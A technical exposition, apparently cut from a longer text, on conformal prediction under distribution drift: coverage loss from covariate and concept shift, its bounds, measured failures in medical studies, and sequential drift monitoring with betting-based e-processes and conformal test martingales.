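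If the hospital recalibrates on the new mix, the threshold rises to about 2.6 and marginal coverage returns to 90%. Coverage in C is still only 81%, so another change in the mix would move marginal coverage again. A threshold of 3.29, which C needs by itself, would keep marginal coverage at 90% or higher for any mix of the three groups, but the prediction sets in A and B would be twice as wide as necessary.

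**Errors shrink in A and B and grow in C.** Now the mix of patients stays the same, but the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.853 in A and B and rises to 2.5 in C. A new drug might have made outcomes more predictable for most patients and less predictable for the rest. The input term is zero, and the outcome term is zero only because a 2.1-point gain from A and B cancels a 2.1-point loss from C. A hospital that counts misses across all patients would see the usual 10%, while 42% of the prediction sets in C would be wrong.

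The cancellation is exact only at this threshold. With a 95% target, the original threshold would have been about 2.54, and the same drift would have reduced marginal coverage to 93.6%. Very large errors also become more common, with the share of scores above 4 rising from 0.9% to 2.2%.

**B and C exchange error sizes.** Finally, suppose the standard deviation in B rises to 2 while that in C falls to 1. B and C are the same size, so 20% of patients still have the larger errors, and the distribution of scores over all patients does not change. Marginal coverage therefore stays at 90%, and would have stayed on target at any other level too, but coverage in B falls from 95.4% to 68.3%. A monitor that uses only the pooled scores cannot detect this drift, however long it runs.

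If C grows to 50% of patients and its standard deviation also rises to 2.5, marginal coverage falls by 13 points. The formula attributes 8 points to inputs and 5 to outcomes. Counting the outcomes first gives 11 for inputs and 2 for outcomes. Neither split is wrong, so anyone who says covariate shift "caused" a certain part of a loss needs to state the order used.

### Bounding the loss

These calculations required full knowledge of the drift. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any drift, in terms of the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same values.

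Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new case's score last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score have changed places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ TV(S, Sⁱ),

where the sum runs over the n calibration cases.

The proof replaces line 3 of the counting argument for exchangeable data, where all n + 1 scores have the same probability of being "strange", or unusually large. Under drift, the new score may be more likely to be strange than calibration score i. Swapping the two scores turns one event into the other, so their probabilities differ by at most TV(S, Sⁱ). Averaging over all the scores gives the bound. If the data are exchangeable, TV(S, Sⁱ) is zero for every i, and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee.

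The same bound holds with the complete data (features and outcomes) in place of the scores. It is never tighter, because the scores are computed from the data, and processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. If the cases are independent and each calibration case has distance d from the new case, each term in the sum is at most 2d − d². We can then calculate both forms for the three drifts, with a large calibration set. The table also includes a version that uses only d for the scores. All figures are percentage points of marginal coverage.

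| | Bound from data | Bound from scores | Score distance d | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C grows | 51 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Errors shrink in A and B, grow in C | 16 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| B and C exchange error sizes | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The growth of C has moved 30% of the caseload, so the distance between the old and new data is 0.3 and the data bound is 2 × 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.51. The bound doesn't depend on whether the groups' scores differ, so it would be just as large if coverage were perfectly even and no coverage had been lost.

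The scores in C overlap heavily with those in A and B. The distance between normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 2 is only 0.32. Moving 30% of the patients from one to the other shifts the score distribution by 0.3 × 0.32, or just under 0.10, which gives the bound of 18 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect the difference between the two forms to be large when the data have many features, because each feature is another way for old and new cases to differ.

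The near-doubling from 10 to 18 arises because exchanging two scores makes the lists S and Sⁱ differ in two places, and either difference can be enough to tell them apart. The exchange also makes the bound very general, because the calibration cases can all have different distributions and depend on one another. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, consider a simpler situation, where all calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes independently from another. The chance that a random threshold covers a given score is between 0 and 1, so its average under the two distributions can differ by at most d, which removes the doubling.

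Coverage is the share of scores below the threshold, so it depends on the cumulative score distribution only at that value. This accounts for the last two points of looseness, from 10 down to 8. When C grows, the share of scores below 1.36 falls by almost 10 points, but the share below 2.0 falls by 8. When the errors shrink in A and B and grow in C, the distributions differ on both sides of the threshold, but the share of scores below it stays the same. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) criticise total variation for ignoring where two score distributions differ. They instead use the Wasserstein distance W, which for scores is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. They bound the change in coverage by √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores.

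The Wasserstein bound isn't necessarily tighter. For the growth of C, W is 0.24 and L is 0.72, so the bound is 59 points, worse than any in the table. Xu and colleagues mainly want a quantity that a model can reduce during training, so W's sensitivity to the position of a change matters more than the bound's tightness. They also split W into parts for covariate shift and concept shift, using the same intermediate step as the formula above, which combines the new inputs with the old relation to outcomes.

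A hospital can't use these bounds to calculate how much coverage it has lost, because they require the distribution of new scores, and computing those scores requires new outcomes. Correia and Louizos partly avoid this problem when the outcome is one of a few labels. The true label of a new case is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible labels. The unknown score distribution therefore lies between two known ones, which gives a bound, often a loose one, on the coverage gap averaged over all target levels.

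The bounds are more useful for showing which drifts are mild. Suppose the hospital calibrates on its latest n patients, cases are independent, and the total-variation distance between any two patients is at most ε times the number of places separating them in the sequence. Then the bound on the loss of coverage is about εn. With ε at 0.01% and 1,000 calibration patients, coverage can fall by up to 10 points. A longer calibration history makes the bound worse because it includes older patients. If the hospital instead weights each patient 1% less than the next more recent one, the bound is 2 points, but the effective number of calibration patients is smaller.

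Barber and colleagues also show that an obvious departure from exchangeability can be nearly harmless. For example, independent cases might have an outcome of 1 with probability 51% in even positions and 49% in odd ones. With enough data, anyone could detect the alternation with near certainty, but coverage falls by at most 4 points because the probabilities for any two cases differ by at most 0.02. A user with a 99% target might still object, since a 4-point drop would raise the miss rate from 1% to 5%.

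In the other direction, Barber and colleagues prove a matching limit on how far drift can raise coverage above the target.

### Measured failures

The electricity experiment shows that an average over time can hide a worse period. Coverage was 85.2% in time order and 89.9% after shuffling. Barber and colleagues predicted the electricity transferred between New South Wales and Victoria from prices and demand in both states. They used only records from 9 a.m. to noon, to remove the daily cycle, and refitted the model at each step to all earlier records. Coverage stayed below target for a long stretch in the middle of the two and a half years and then recovered. They attribute this to noisier transfers in that period, which suggests a change in the outcome term, though the comparison with shuffled records can't separate changes in inputs from changes in outcomes.

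The simulations kept the distribution of the inputs fixed and changed only their relation to the outcome. With a 90% target and 2,000 cases, coverage averaged 83.5% when the relation changed abruptly twice and 83.8% when it changed gradually. Coverage fell steeply after each abrupt change and declined slowly during the gradual one.

Medical images provide cleaner examples of both terms. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five neural networks to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three clinics and calibrated them with 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on other images from those clinics, but not on images from two new clinics. It also missed the target when the researchers resampled images from the familiar clinics to change the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue. Resampling changed only those proportions,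 so the loss must come from coverage that already differed between the two labels. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored marginal coverage there. Mehrtens and colleagues plot these results without listing the exact losses.

In a separate test on seven skin conditions, overall coverage was on target, but harmless moles had more than the target coverage and all the other conditions, including melanoma, had less. A clinic that sees a higher proportion of melanomas than the calibration set contained would have lower overall coverage, even with identical equipment.

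Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, tested the effect of the mix on a larger scale. They took photographs from 26 domains, such as different kinds of animal or object, and created 100 test populations that differed only in how common each domain was. With a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage was too low in some populations and too high in others. Using the threshold for the hardest domain kept coverage high enough in every population, but far above the target. Similarly, when they set a threshold for flagging a language model's false answers to trivia and mathematics questions, the share of false answers it caught varied with the mix of questions. The test populations were deliberately extreme, with a few domains usually dominating, so the experiment shows that the mix alone can break coverage but not how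 often this happens in practice.

The largest loss of coverage comes from a study of kidney disease. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, using 279 patients for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. Coverage on the test patients ranged from 80.3% to 98.4%, against a target of 90%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, it ranged from 20.6% to 24.7%.

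Kidney disease was much less common in the Boston data (23.7% of patients) than in the Indian data (62.5%). This label shift can't explain the loss of coverage, at least for the naive Bayes classifier, which had the highest coverage of the models. It gave each Indian test patient a single label and was wrong about only one, who had the disease. If only the share of ill patients had changed, its coverage would have risen to about 99%. Nearly all of the fall to 24.7% must therefore come from a change in the model's inputs for ill or healthy patients.

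The change has several likely causes. Seven of the model's 24 features were missing from the Boston records, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The Boston patients' labels also came from a formula for kidney function. The models may have called almost everyone ill. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a prediction set with one label and was right about 23 of the 97, exactly the number who had the disease. Another model gave more than half of the patients an empty set, which is always a miss. Eniolade describes the exercise as a stress test rather than an estimate of performance in deployment, and this is the right reading given so few patients and so many missing features. The exercise does show that a predictor can go from nearly perfect test results to being wrong three times out of four without any change to the predictor.

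### How much a better score helps

If covariate shift only exposes uneven coverage, a score that makes coverage even should remove the problem. Gibbs and colleagues accept this for scores from a correct statistical model, where their method would need to make only small adjustments. In the three-group example, the noise-adjusted score evens out coverage across the groups, so marginal coverage stays at 90% even if C grows to 50% or 100% of patients.

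The protection depends on how accurately the noise is estimated. Suppose the hospital believes that the standard deviation in C is 1.5 when it is really 2. Coverage before the drift is then 81% in C and 92% in A and B, and when C grows to half of all patients, marginal coverage falls to 86.7%, which is still better than 81.9%. Noise estimates also tend to be worst for rare kinds of patient, because the training data contain few of them, and a shift may make those patients common. In the covariate-shift version of the theorem by Min and colleagues, one part of the error bound comes from different inputs needing different thresholds. That part disappears if a score makes the thresholds equal, however the inputs shift. But another part grows with how strongly the shift favours some inputs over others.

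Barber and colleagues compared two scores on real election data, predicting how the Democratic vote in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957, with features describing each county's population, including age, income, education and ethnicity. With a 90% target, coverage was 74.3% with the absolute error as the score, and 78.2% with quantile regression, which lets the width of the range vary with the features. Quantile regression therefore recovered about a quarter of the lost coverage. It's unclear how much of the remaining loss came from imperfect estimates and how much from concept shift, because counties with similar populations may have voted differently in different parts of the country.

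Concept shift defeats the objection even when the score was perfect at calibration. The noise-adjusted score depends on the old standard deviations, and once those change, it produces sets of the wrong width. For the same three drifts as before, coverage with the correct noise-adjusted score is:

| | A | B | C | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
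| C grows to 50% of patients | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Errors shrink in A and B and grow in C | 94.6% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| B and C exchange error sizes | 90.0% | 58.9% | 99.9% | 85.8% |

When errors shrink in A and B and grow in C, marginal coverage rises, so a hospital that watches only the average might think the predictor has improved. Coverage in C is still higher than the 57.6% it had with the plain absolute error.

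When B and C exchange error sizes, the better score does more harm than the plain one. It gives narrow sets to B, whose outcomes have become noisy, and wide sets to C, where narrow ones would now be enough. Coverage in B is 58.9%, compared with 68.3% for the plain score. Marginal coverage falls too, but the hospital can at least notice that drop, whereas under the plain score marginal coverage stayed at exactly 90%.

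To repair the score, the hospital needs enough outcomes from after the change to estimate the new noise in each group. Adjusting the threshold as misses come in can bring average coverage back to 90%, but a single threshold can't correct the relative widths of the sets in B and C.

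## What separates drift from noise

The coverage figures in the three-group example are exact because the example specifies every distribution. A real hospital has only a record of which prediction sets contained the truth. If 15 of the last 100 did not, the predictor may have got worse, or the hospital may have had an unlucky run of patients.

### How large the noise is

Suppose true coverage is 90% and cases are independent. The share of covered cases in a window of m cases then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/m). For 100 cases, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the chance of 15 or more misses is about 7%. A hospital that checks a fresh window of 100 cases every week should expect to see that many misses about four times a year without any drift.

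The calibration set adds a second kind of noise, which a longer window can't remove. Its size is easy to derive if the cases are independent and no scores are tied.

1. Replace each score by its percentile, the share of all patients with a smaller score. The percentiles of the n calibration cases are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. Its percentile is the share of new patients whose scores fall below it, which is the predictor's true coverage.
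3. True coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, and this has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases, k is 901 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has variance ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), so the standard deviation here is about 0.95 percentage points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases because coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%. Marques (2023) calculates in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that a hospital needs 3,448 cases for a 95% chance of coverage within one point of 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if scores can tie, low coverage is no more likely than the Beta distribution implies.

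The two kinds of noise combine as follows, in percentage points, for a predictor with 1,000 calibration cases.

| Cases in the window | Noise from the window | Noise from calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Calibration accounts for more of the noise as the window grows, from hardly any in small windows to nearly all in large ones. A hospital with 10,000 outcomes could therefore be almost certain that coverage is 89% and still not know whether anything has changed since calibration.

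The misses are also dependent, because the new cases share a calibration set. Marques shows that if j of the first m new cases are covered, the next one is covered with probability (k + j)/(n + m + 1). This is Pólya's urn again, starting with 901 white marbles and 100 black ones. If 20 of the first 100 cases are misses, the probability that the next is a miss rises from 10.0% to 10.9%. It rises even without drift because the misses are evidence that the calibration set was unlucky.

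### Looking more than once

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to one look at the data. Twenty independent tests produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For weekly tests over a year, the probability is 93%.

Tests that reuse earlier data are correlated, which slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of zeros and ones with a mean of 0.6 and calculated a standard lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. When they calculated the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

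One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. The i-th test can have an error rate of 6α/(π²i²), since these rates add up to α. With α at 5%, the hundredth test then has an error rate of about 0.0003%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this correction loses a lot of power, because it treats the tests as if they had no data in common.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

Let T be the number of the case at which a monitor raises its first alarm, with T = ∞ if it never does. There are two common ways to measure false alarms when nothing has changed:

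- the false-alarm probability is P(T < ∞), the chance of ever raising an alarm;
- the average run length is E[T], the expected time to the first alarm.

If the change comes after case ν and the alarm after that, the detection delay is T − ν.

If there is no drift, a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If its probability of ever raising one were 5%, there would be a 95% chance that it ran forever without an alarm, so its average run length would be infinite.

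The choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) recommend limiting the false-alarm probability when those consequences are unacceptable, as they might be if the hospital withdraws the predictor. If an alarm only leads someone to spend an afternoon checking records, an average run length of several thousand cases may be enough.

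A long average run length can hide early false alarms, though. If a monitor raises a false alarm at the first case in half of its runs and at case 1,999 in the other half, its average run length is 1,000. Even a monitor with a constant 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each case, which also has an average run length of 1,000, has a 10% chance of raising one within 105 cases.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which evidence for the change cannot accumulate at any positive rate, yet a rule meets any chosen average run length with a worst-case delay of at most two observations. A stricter requirement caps the chance of a false alarm in the first t cases at t/b, where b is the desired average run length. The steady monitor meets this requirement, but the coin-tossing monitor doesn't.

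Delay also needs a definition, because it can depend on when the change happens. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) uses Pollak's criterion, which averages the delay over runs without an earlier false alarm and takes the worst case over all possible change times. Lorden's criterion is stricter because it also assumes the least favourable data before the change.

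A monitor that has to estimate normal behavior from the same stream it is checking may be unable to detect a change at the very start. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that if the change comes right after the first observation, the data look just like a stream that never changed. A coverage monitor avoids this problem because the user specifies the normal miss rate in advance.

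### Testing by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test a hypothesis while checking the data any number of times. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy has an expected profit, so a large profit is evidence against it.

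For coverage, the hypothesis is that every new case has at most a 10% chance of being a miss, whatever happened before. Let M be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Before each case the bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 10, using only earlier cases, and the outcome multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(M − 0.1).

This factor averages 1 if the chance of a miss is exactly 10%, and at most 1 if the chance is lower. The limits on λ keep wealth from becoming negative, but a stake of 10 would reduce it to zero at the first covered case, and it would stay there. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses the same kind of bet for the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1.

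The best stake depends on the change the bettor expects. Wealth multiplies from case to case, so its logarithm adds up, and a bettor who wants fast growth should maximise the expected logarithm. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the best bet by this measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under the suspected miss rate divided by its probability under the hypothesis.

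When group C grew to half of all patients, the overall miss rate rose to 18.1%. A bettor who suspects this rate should choose λ = 0.9, which multiplies wealth by 0.181/0.1 = 1.81 after a miss and by 0.819/0.9 = 0.91 after a covered case. The bet is fair at a miss rate of 10%, since the expected multiplier is then 0.1 × 1.81 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1.

| Case | Result | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | covered | 0.91 | 0.91 |
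| 2 | missed | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| 3 | covered | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| 4 | covered | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| 5 | missed | 1.81 | 2.47 |
| 6 | covered | 0.91 | 2.25 |

Two misses in six cases have slightly more than doubled the wealth, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Ville's inequality gives a standard for strong evidence. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is at most α. The proof has three steps.

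1. Let T be the first time that wealth reaches 1/α, and have the bettor stop betting at that point. Stopping is itself an allowed strategy (λ = 0 from then on), so expected wealth after any number n of cases is still at most 1.
2. If T ≤ n, the bettor has at least 1/α after n cases. Otherwise the bettor has at least 0.
3. Expected wealth is therefore at least P(T ≤ n)/α. Since it is also at most 1, P(T ≤ n) ≤ α. This is true for every n, so P(T < ∞) ≤ α.

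To keep the false-alarm probability below 1%, the hospital raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100. This limit holds even if the hospital checks the wealth after every patient indefinitely, but the test requires stronger evidence at any particular time than a test designed for that time alone. At 90% coverage, eighteen or more misses in the first 100 cases would happen only about 1% of the time, yet eighteen misses bring the wealth only to 19. Twenty-one misses bring it to 150, which is enough to raise the alarm.

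The monitor's false-alarm guarantee holds for a true miss rate of 10%, but calibration noise can push the rate above that before any drift. About 6% of calibration sets of 1,000 cases give coverage below 88.5%. At 88.5% coverage, the upper bound on the monitor's false-alarm probability rises from 1% to about 7%.

### From one bettor to many

For some hypotheses, including exchangeability, a single bettor who sees all the data can't make money even when the hypothesis is false. An e-process gets round this. It runs a separate betting game against each distribution that the hypothesis allows, and reports the smallest wealth among them. Formally, it is a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis, whenever one stops. Step 1 of the proof needs nothing more, so Ville's inequality still applies. (Conformal test martingales instead restrict what the bettor sees to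 conformal p-values.)

In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) shows that every monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α is equivalent to an e-process with an alarm threshold. The e-process can be 0 before the alarm and 1/α afterwards. Choosing such a monitor therefore amounts to choosing a betting strategy.

A bettor who starts long before the drift typically loses almost all their wealth before it begins, and must win it back. With λ = 0.9 and a miss rate of 10%, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.026 per case on average. After 1,000 cases without drift, the bettor typically has less than a hundred-billionth of a unit left. If the miss rate then rises to 18.1%, it takes about 850 cases to get back to 1 unit and another 150 to reach 100.

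Starting new bettors along the way avoids most of this delay. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) introduced a framework that includes starting a new bettor with 1 unit at every case and raising an alarm when their total wealth reaches b. If nothing has changed, the expected total after t cases is at most t, and the expected total at the random time T of the alarm is at most E[T], the average run length. The total is at least b when the alarm is raised, so the average run length is at least b. In the example, the bettor who starts just as the drift begins reaches 10,000 after about 300 cases, so a monitor with an average run length of at least 10,000 has a typical delay of about 300 cases instead of 1,000.

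To limit the false-alarm probability instead, the bettors must share a single unit of starting money. Saha and Ramdas give the bettor who starts at case s a share proportional to 1/(s × (1 + log s)²). With a 1% false-alarm probability, detecting a change that comes after 1,000 quiet cases then takes about 540 cases. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, because later bettors start with less.

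### The fewest cases that can reveal a drift

Better betting can shorten the delay only up to a point. The limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the new distribution is the true one. For a miss rate that rises from p to q it is

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

with natural logarithms. This is also the rate at which the best bettor's log wealth grows after the drift. Reaching 1/α therefore takes about log(1/α)/KL cases if the drift is present from the start.

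Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test does better on average if its false-alarm probability is at most α, it is certain to detect the drift eventually, and cases are independent with a fixed distribution. The reason is that a test can't extract more information than the data contain:

1. Each case contributes KL of information on average, so a test that stops at T has E[T] × KL to work with.
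2. An alarm has probability 1 if the drift is real and at most α if it isn't. The divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with these probabilities is at least log(1/α).
3. Turning data into a yes-or-no answer can't increase the divergence, so E[T] × KL ≥ log(1/α).

The table gives the limit for a rise from a 10% miss rate, when the monitor knows both rates.

| Miss rate after the drift | KL | Cases at α = 5% | Cases at α = 1% | Cases at α = 0.1% |
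|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.0005 | 5,500 | 8,500 | 12,800 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 240 | 380 | 560 |
| 18.1% | 0.0302 | 100 | 150 | 230 |

Every case counted needs a known outcome, so a hospital that learns a patient's outcome after six months has to add six months to the delay. The delays are also averages, and for the rise to 18.1% at α = 1%, the standard deviation is about 110 cases.

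The number of cases needed to detect drift depends far more on the size of the change than on the false-alarm probability, α. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% increases that number by half, but halving a small change roughly quadruples it. Large changes take few cases to detect, and about four patients would have been enough to reveal the failure of the kidney-disease models that missed three-quarters of outcomes in Boston.

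Continuous monitoring adds little to the number of cases needed to detect a change of known size. A single test at the 1% significance level, on a date fixed in advance, would need about 220 cases for a 90% chance of detecting the rise to 18.1%. The betting monitor needs 150 on average and is certain to detect the rise eventually.

Detecting a change takes more cases when its size is unknown. The bet designed for 18.1% makes money in the long run only if the miss rate is above 13.7%, so it may never detect a rise to 12%. A bettor can instead divide the starting money equally among ten bets aimed at different rates. The total is always at least a tenth of what the best bet would have made with all the money, so dividing it adds at most log(10)/KL cases, or about 76 if one of the bets is aimed at 18.1%. Agrawal and colleagues prove that for very small changes of unknown size, the required number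 of cases must grow like log log(1/KL)/KL instead of 1/KL.

Similar limits apply to monitors with a finite average run length. Ram and Ramdas prove that the worst-case delay is at least about log(b)/KL as the average run length b grows, and that a betting monitor achieves this bound for quantities between 0 and 1, such as M.

If the drift doesn't change the distribution of the monitor's inputs, the KL divergence is zero and the limit is infinite. This happens with pooled scores when groups B and C swap error sizes.

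A very sensitive monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing has changed. With 1,000 calibration cases, a true coverage of 89% is only about one standard deviation below average, so it is common even without drift. A bet aimed at an 11% miss rate would still raise an alarm after about 8,500 cases on average. Coverage would indeed be below 90%, but it would have been there since deployment. To avoid such alarms, the hospital can measure the predictor's miss rate on a separate labelled sample before deployment, or ignore increases below some tolerance; Podkopaev and Ramdas do both.

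The question of whether a record of misses shows drift or noise therefore makes little sense without a stated size of change, error criterion and number of observations. Suppose a hospital learns 20 outcomes a week and accepts a 1% false-alarm probability. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 18.1% when monitoring begins, the best possible monitor takes about eight weeks on average to detect it. If the rate rises only to 12%, detection takes about two years, so a year without an alarm is little evidence that coverage is still 90%.

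## Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale works by betting on how each new score ranks among the earlier ones. This uses more of each score than counting misses, which treats a score just above the threshold the same as one ten times larger. It also needs no assumption about the normal miss rate, whereas a monitor that counts misses compares the miss rate with a target that the predictor may never have met, because of calibration noise.

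In the three-group example, when group C grows to half of all patients, the KL divergence per case is 0.040 for the scores and 0.030 for the record of misses. At a false-alarm probability of 1%, using the scores reduces the average number of cases needed to detect the drift from about 150 to about 120.

### Betting on ranks

For each new case, the method works like this:

1. Compute the case's score, using a rule fixed in advance.
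2. Rank the score among all n scores so far, including the calibration scores and the new one, and turn the rank into a randomised conformal p-value as before: p = (larger scores + ξ × equal scores) / n, with ξ random between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the bettor's wealth by f(p). The betting function f must be chosen before the case arrives, can't be negative, and must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The bet is then fair if p is uniform.
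4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise, keep the case in the reference set and wait for the next one.

By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α if the p-values are independent and uniform. Exchangeability makes each p-value uniform, as shown above. It also makes them independent, because knowing which score came last doesn't help predict the order of the others, and the earlier p-values depend only on that order. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the p-values would be dependent if the method compared every new case with the same calibration set.

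The blood-pressure example has ten calibration scores: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 17. If the next patient's score is 14, only 17 is larger among the eleven scores so far. With ξ = 0.4, the p-value is (1 + 0.4)/11 = 0.127. The patient after that has a score of 10, and three of the twelve scores are larger: 12, 14 and 17. The table continues for five patients and shows three bettors who each start with 1 unit. The linear bettor uses f(p) = 1.5 − p, and the power bettor uses f(p) = 0.5/√p.

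| Score | Larger scores | ξ | p-value | Linear bettor | Power bettor | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.127 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.308 | 1.64 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 2.39 | 3.22 | 1.22 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.157 | 3.21 | 4.06 | 1.46 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.573 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 1.38 |

The score of 19 is the largest so far. It multiplies the power bettor's wealth by 2.55 and the linear bettor's by 1.46. The score of 7 that follows is unremarkable, so the power bettor loses a third of their wealth and the linear bettor loses 7%.

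### Why the bettor sees only p-values

Reducing the data to p-values discards information, but a bettor who sees all the data can't make money betting against exchangeability (Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen, 2022). *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) explains that if a martingale uses the full data and is fair under every exchangeable distribution, it never moves from its starting value.

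Coin tosses show why. Suppose the bettor has seen all earlier tosses, and the next one will multiply their wealth by h if it is heads and by t if it is tails. Tosses of a coin are exchangeable whatever its probability q of landing heads, so the bet has to be fair for every q:

q × h + (1 − q) × t = 1 for all q between 0 and 1.

The only solution is h = t = 1, which means not betting. Any bet on heads that is fair for a 50% coin makes money on average on a 60% coin, even though the 60% coin's tosses are also exchangeable.

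P-values avoid this problem because they are uniform for any data distribution, so the same odds are always fair. But the bettor must then use only the p-values, even to choose a score. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas illustrate why with a score that is 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other. With continuous data, the newest case always gets the highest score, so the wealth of a bettor on small p-values grows even without drift.

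### Which bet suits which change

**Power bets** have the form f(p) = θp^(θ−1), with θ between 0 and 1. They pay when p is small, meaning a score is unusually large, and the payment grows without limit as p approaches 0. They suit drift that makes some predictions badly wrong. A lower θ makes the bet more aggressive. At θ = 0.5, the bettor loses money whenever p is above 0.25. At θ = 0.15, the bet multiplies the bettor's money by 7.5 at p = 0.01 but loses money whenever p is above 0.11, which happens 89% of the time if nothing has changed.

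**The Simple Jumper** is for a bettor who doesn't know whether scores will rise or fall. It uses linear bets, f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the bettor starts by dividing the money equally among three accounts. One account is for bets on small p-values (ε = −1), one is for bets on large p-values (ε = 1), and one holds money that isn't bet (ε = 0). Before each case, the bettor takes 1% from every account and divides it equally among the three.

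In the worked example, the first p-value changes the accounts from 0.333 each to 0.458, 0.209 and 0.333, which still add up to 1. By the fourth patient, the account betting on small p-values holds 1.06 of the total 1.46. The 1% transfer ensures that every account starts each round with at least 1/300 of the money, so the bettor can bet the other way if the drift reverses.

**Legendre bets** detect changes that leave the average p-value at 0.5, which the Simple Jumper misses. Suppose the score is the signed error, the outcome minus the prediction, and errors become more spread out in both directions. The p-values then gather near 0 and 1, and the jumper's gains and losses roughly cancel. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the linear bet with 1 + εPₖ(p), where Pₖ is the shifted Legendre polynomial of degree k and ε is between −1 and 1. The first two are

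P₁(p) = 2p − 1 and P₂(p) = 6p² − 6p + 1.

Each polynomial averages zero over the interval from 0 to 1, so the bet is fair. Degree 1 gives the Simple Jumper's linear bets. At degree 2, a positive ε increases the capital when p-values are near 0 or 1, and a negative ε does so when they are near 0.5. Degrees 3 and 4 respond to changes in skewness and tail weight.

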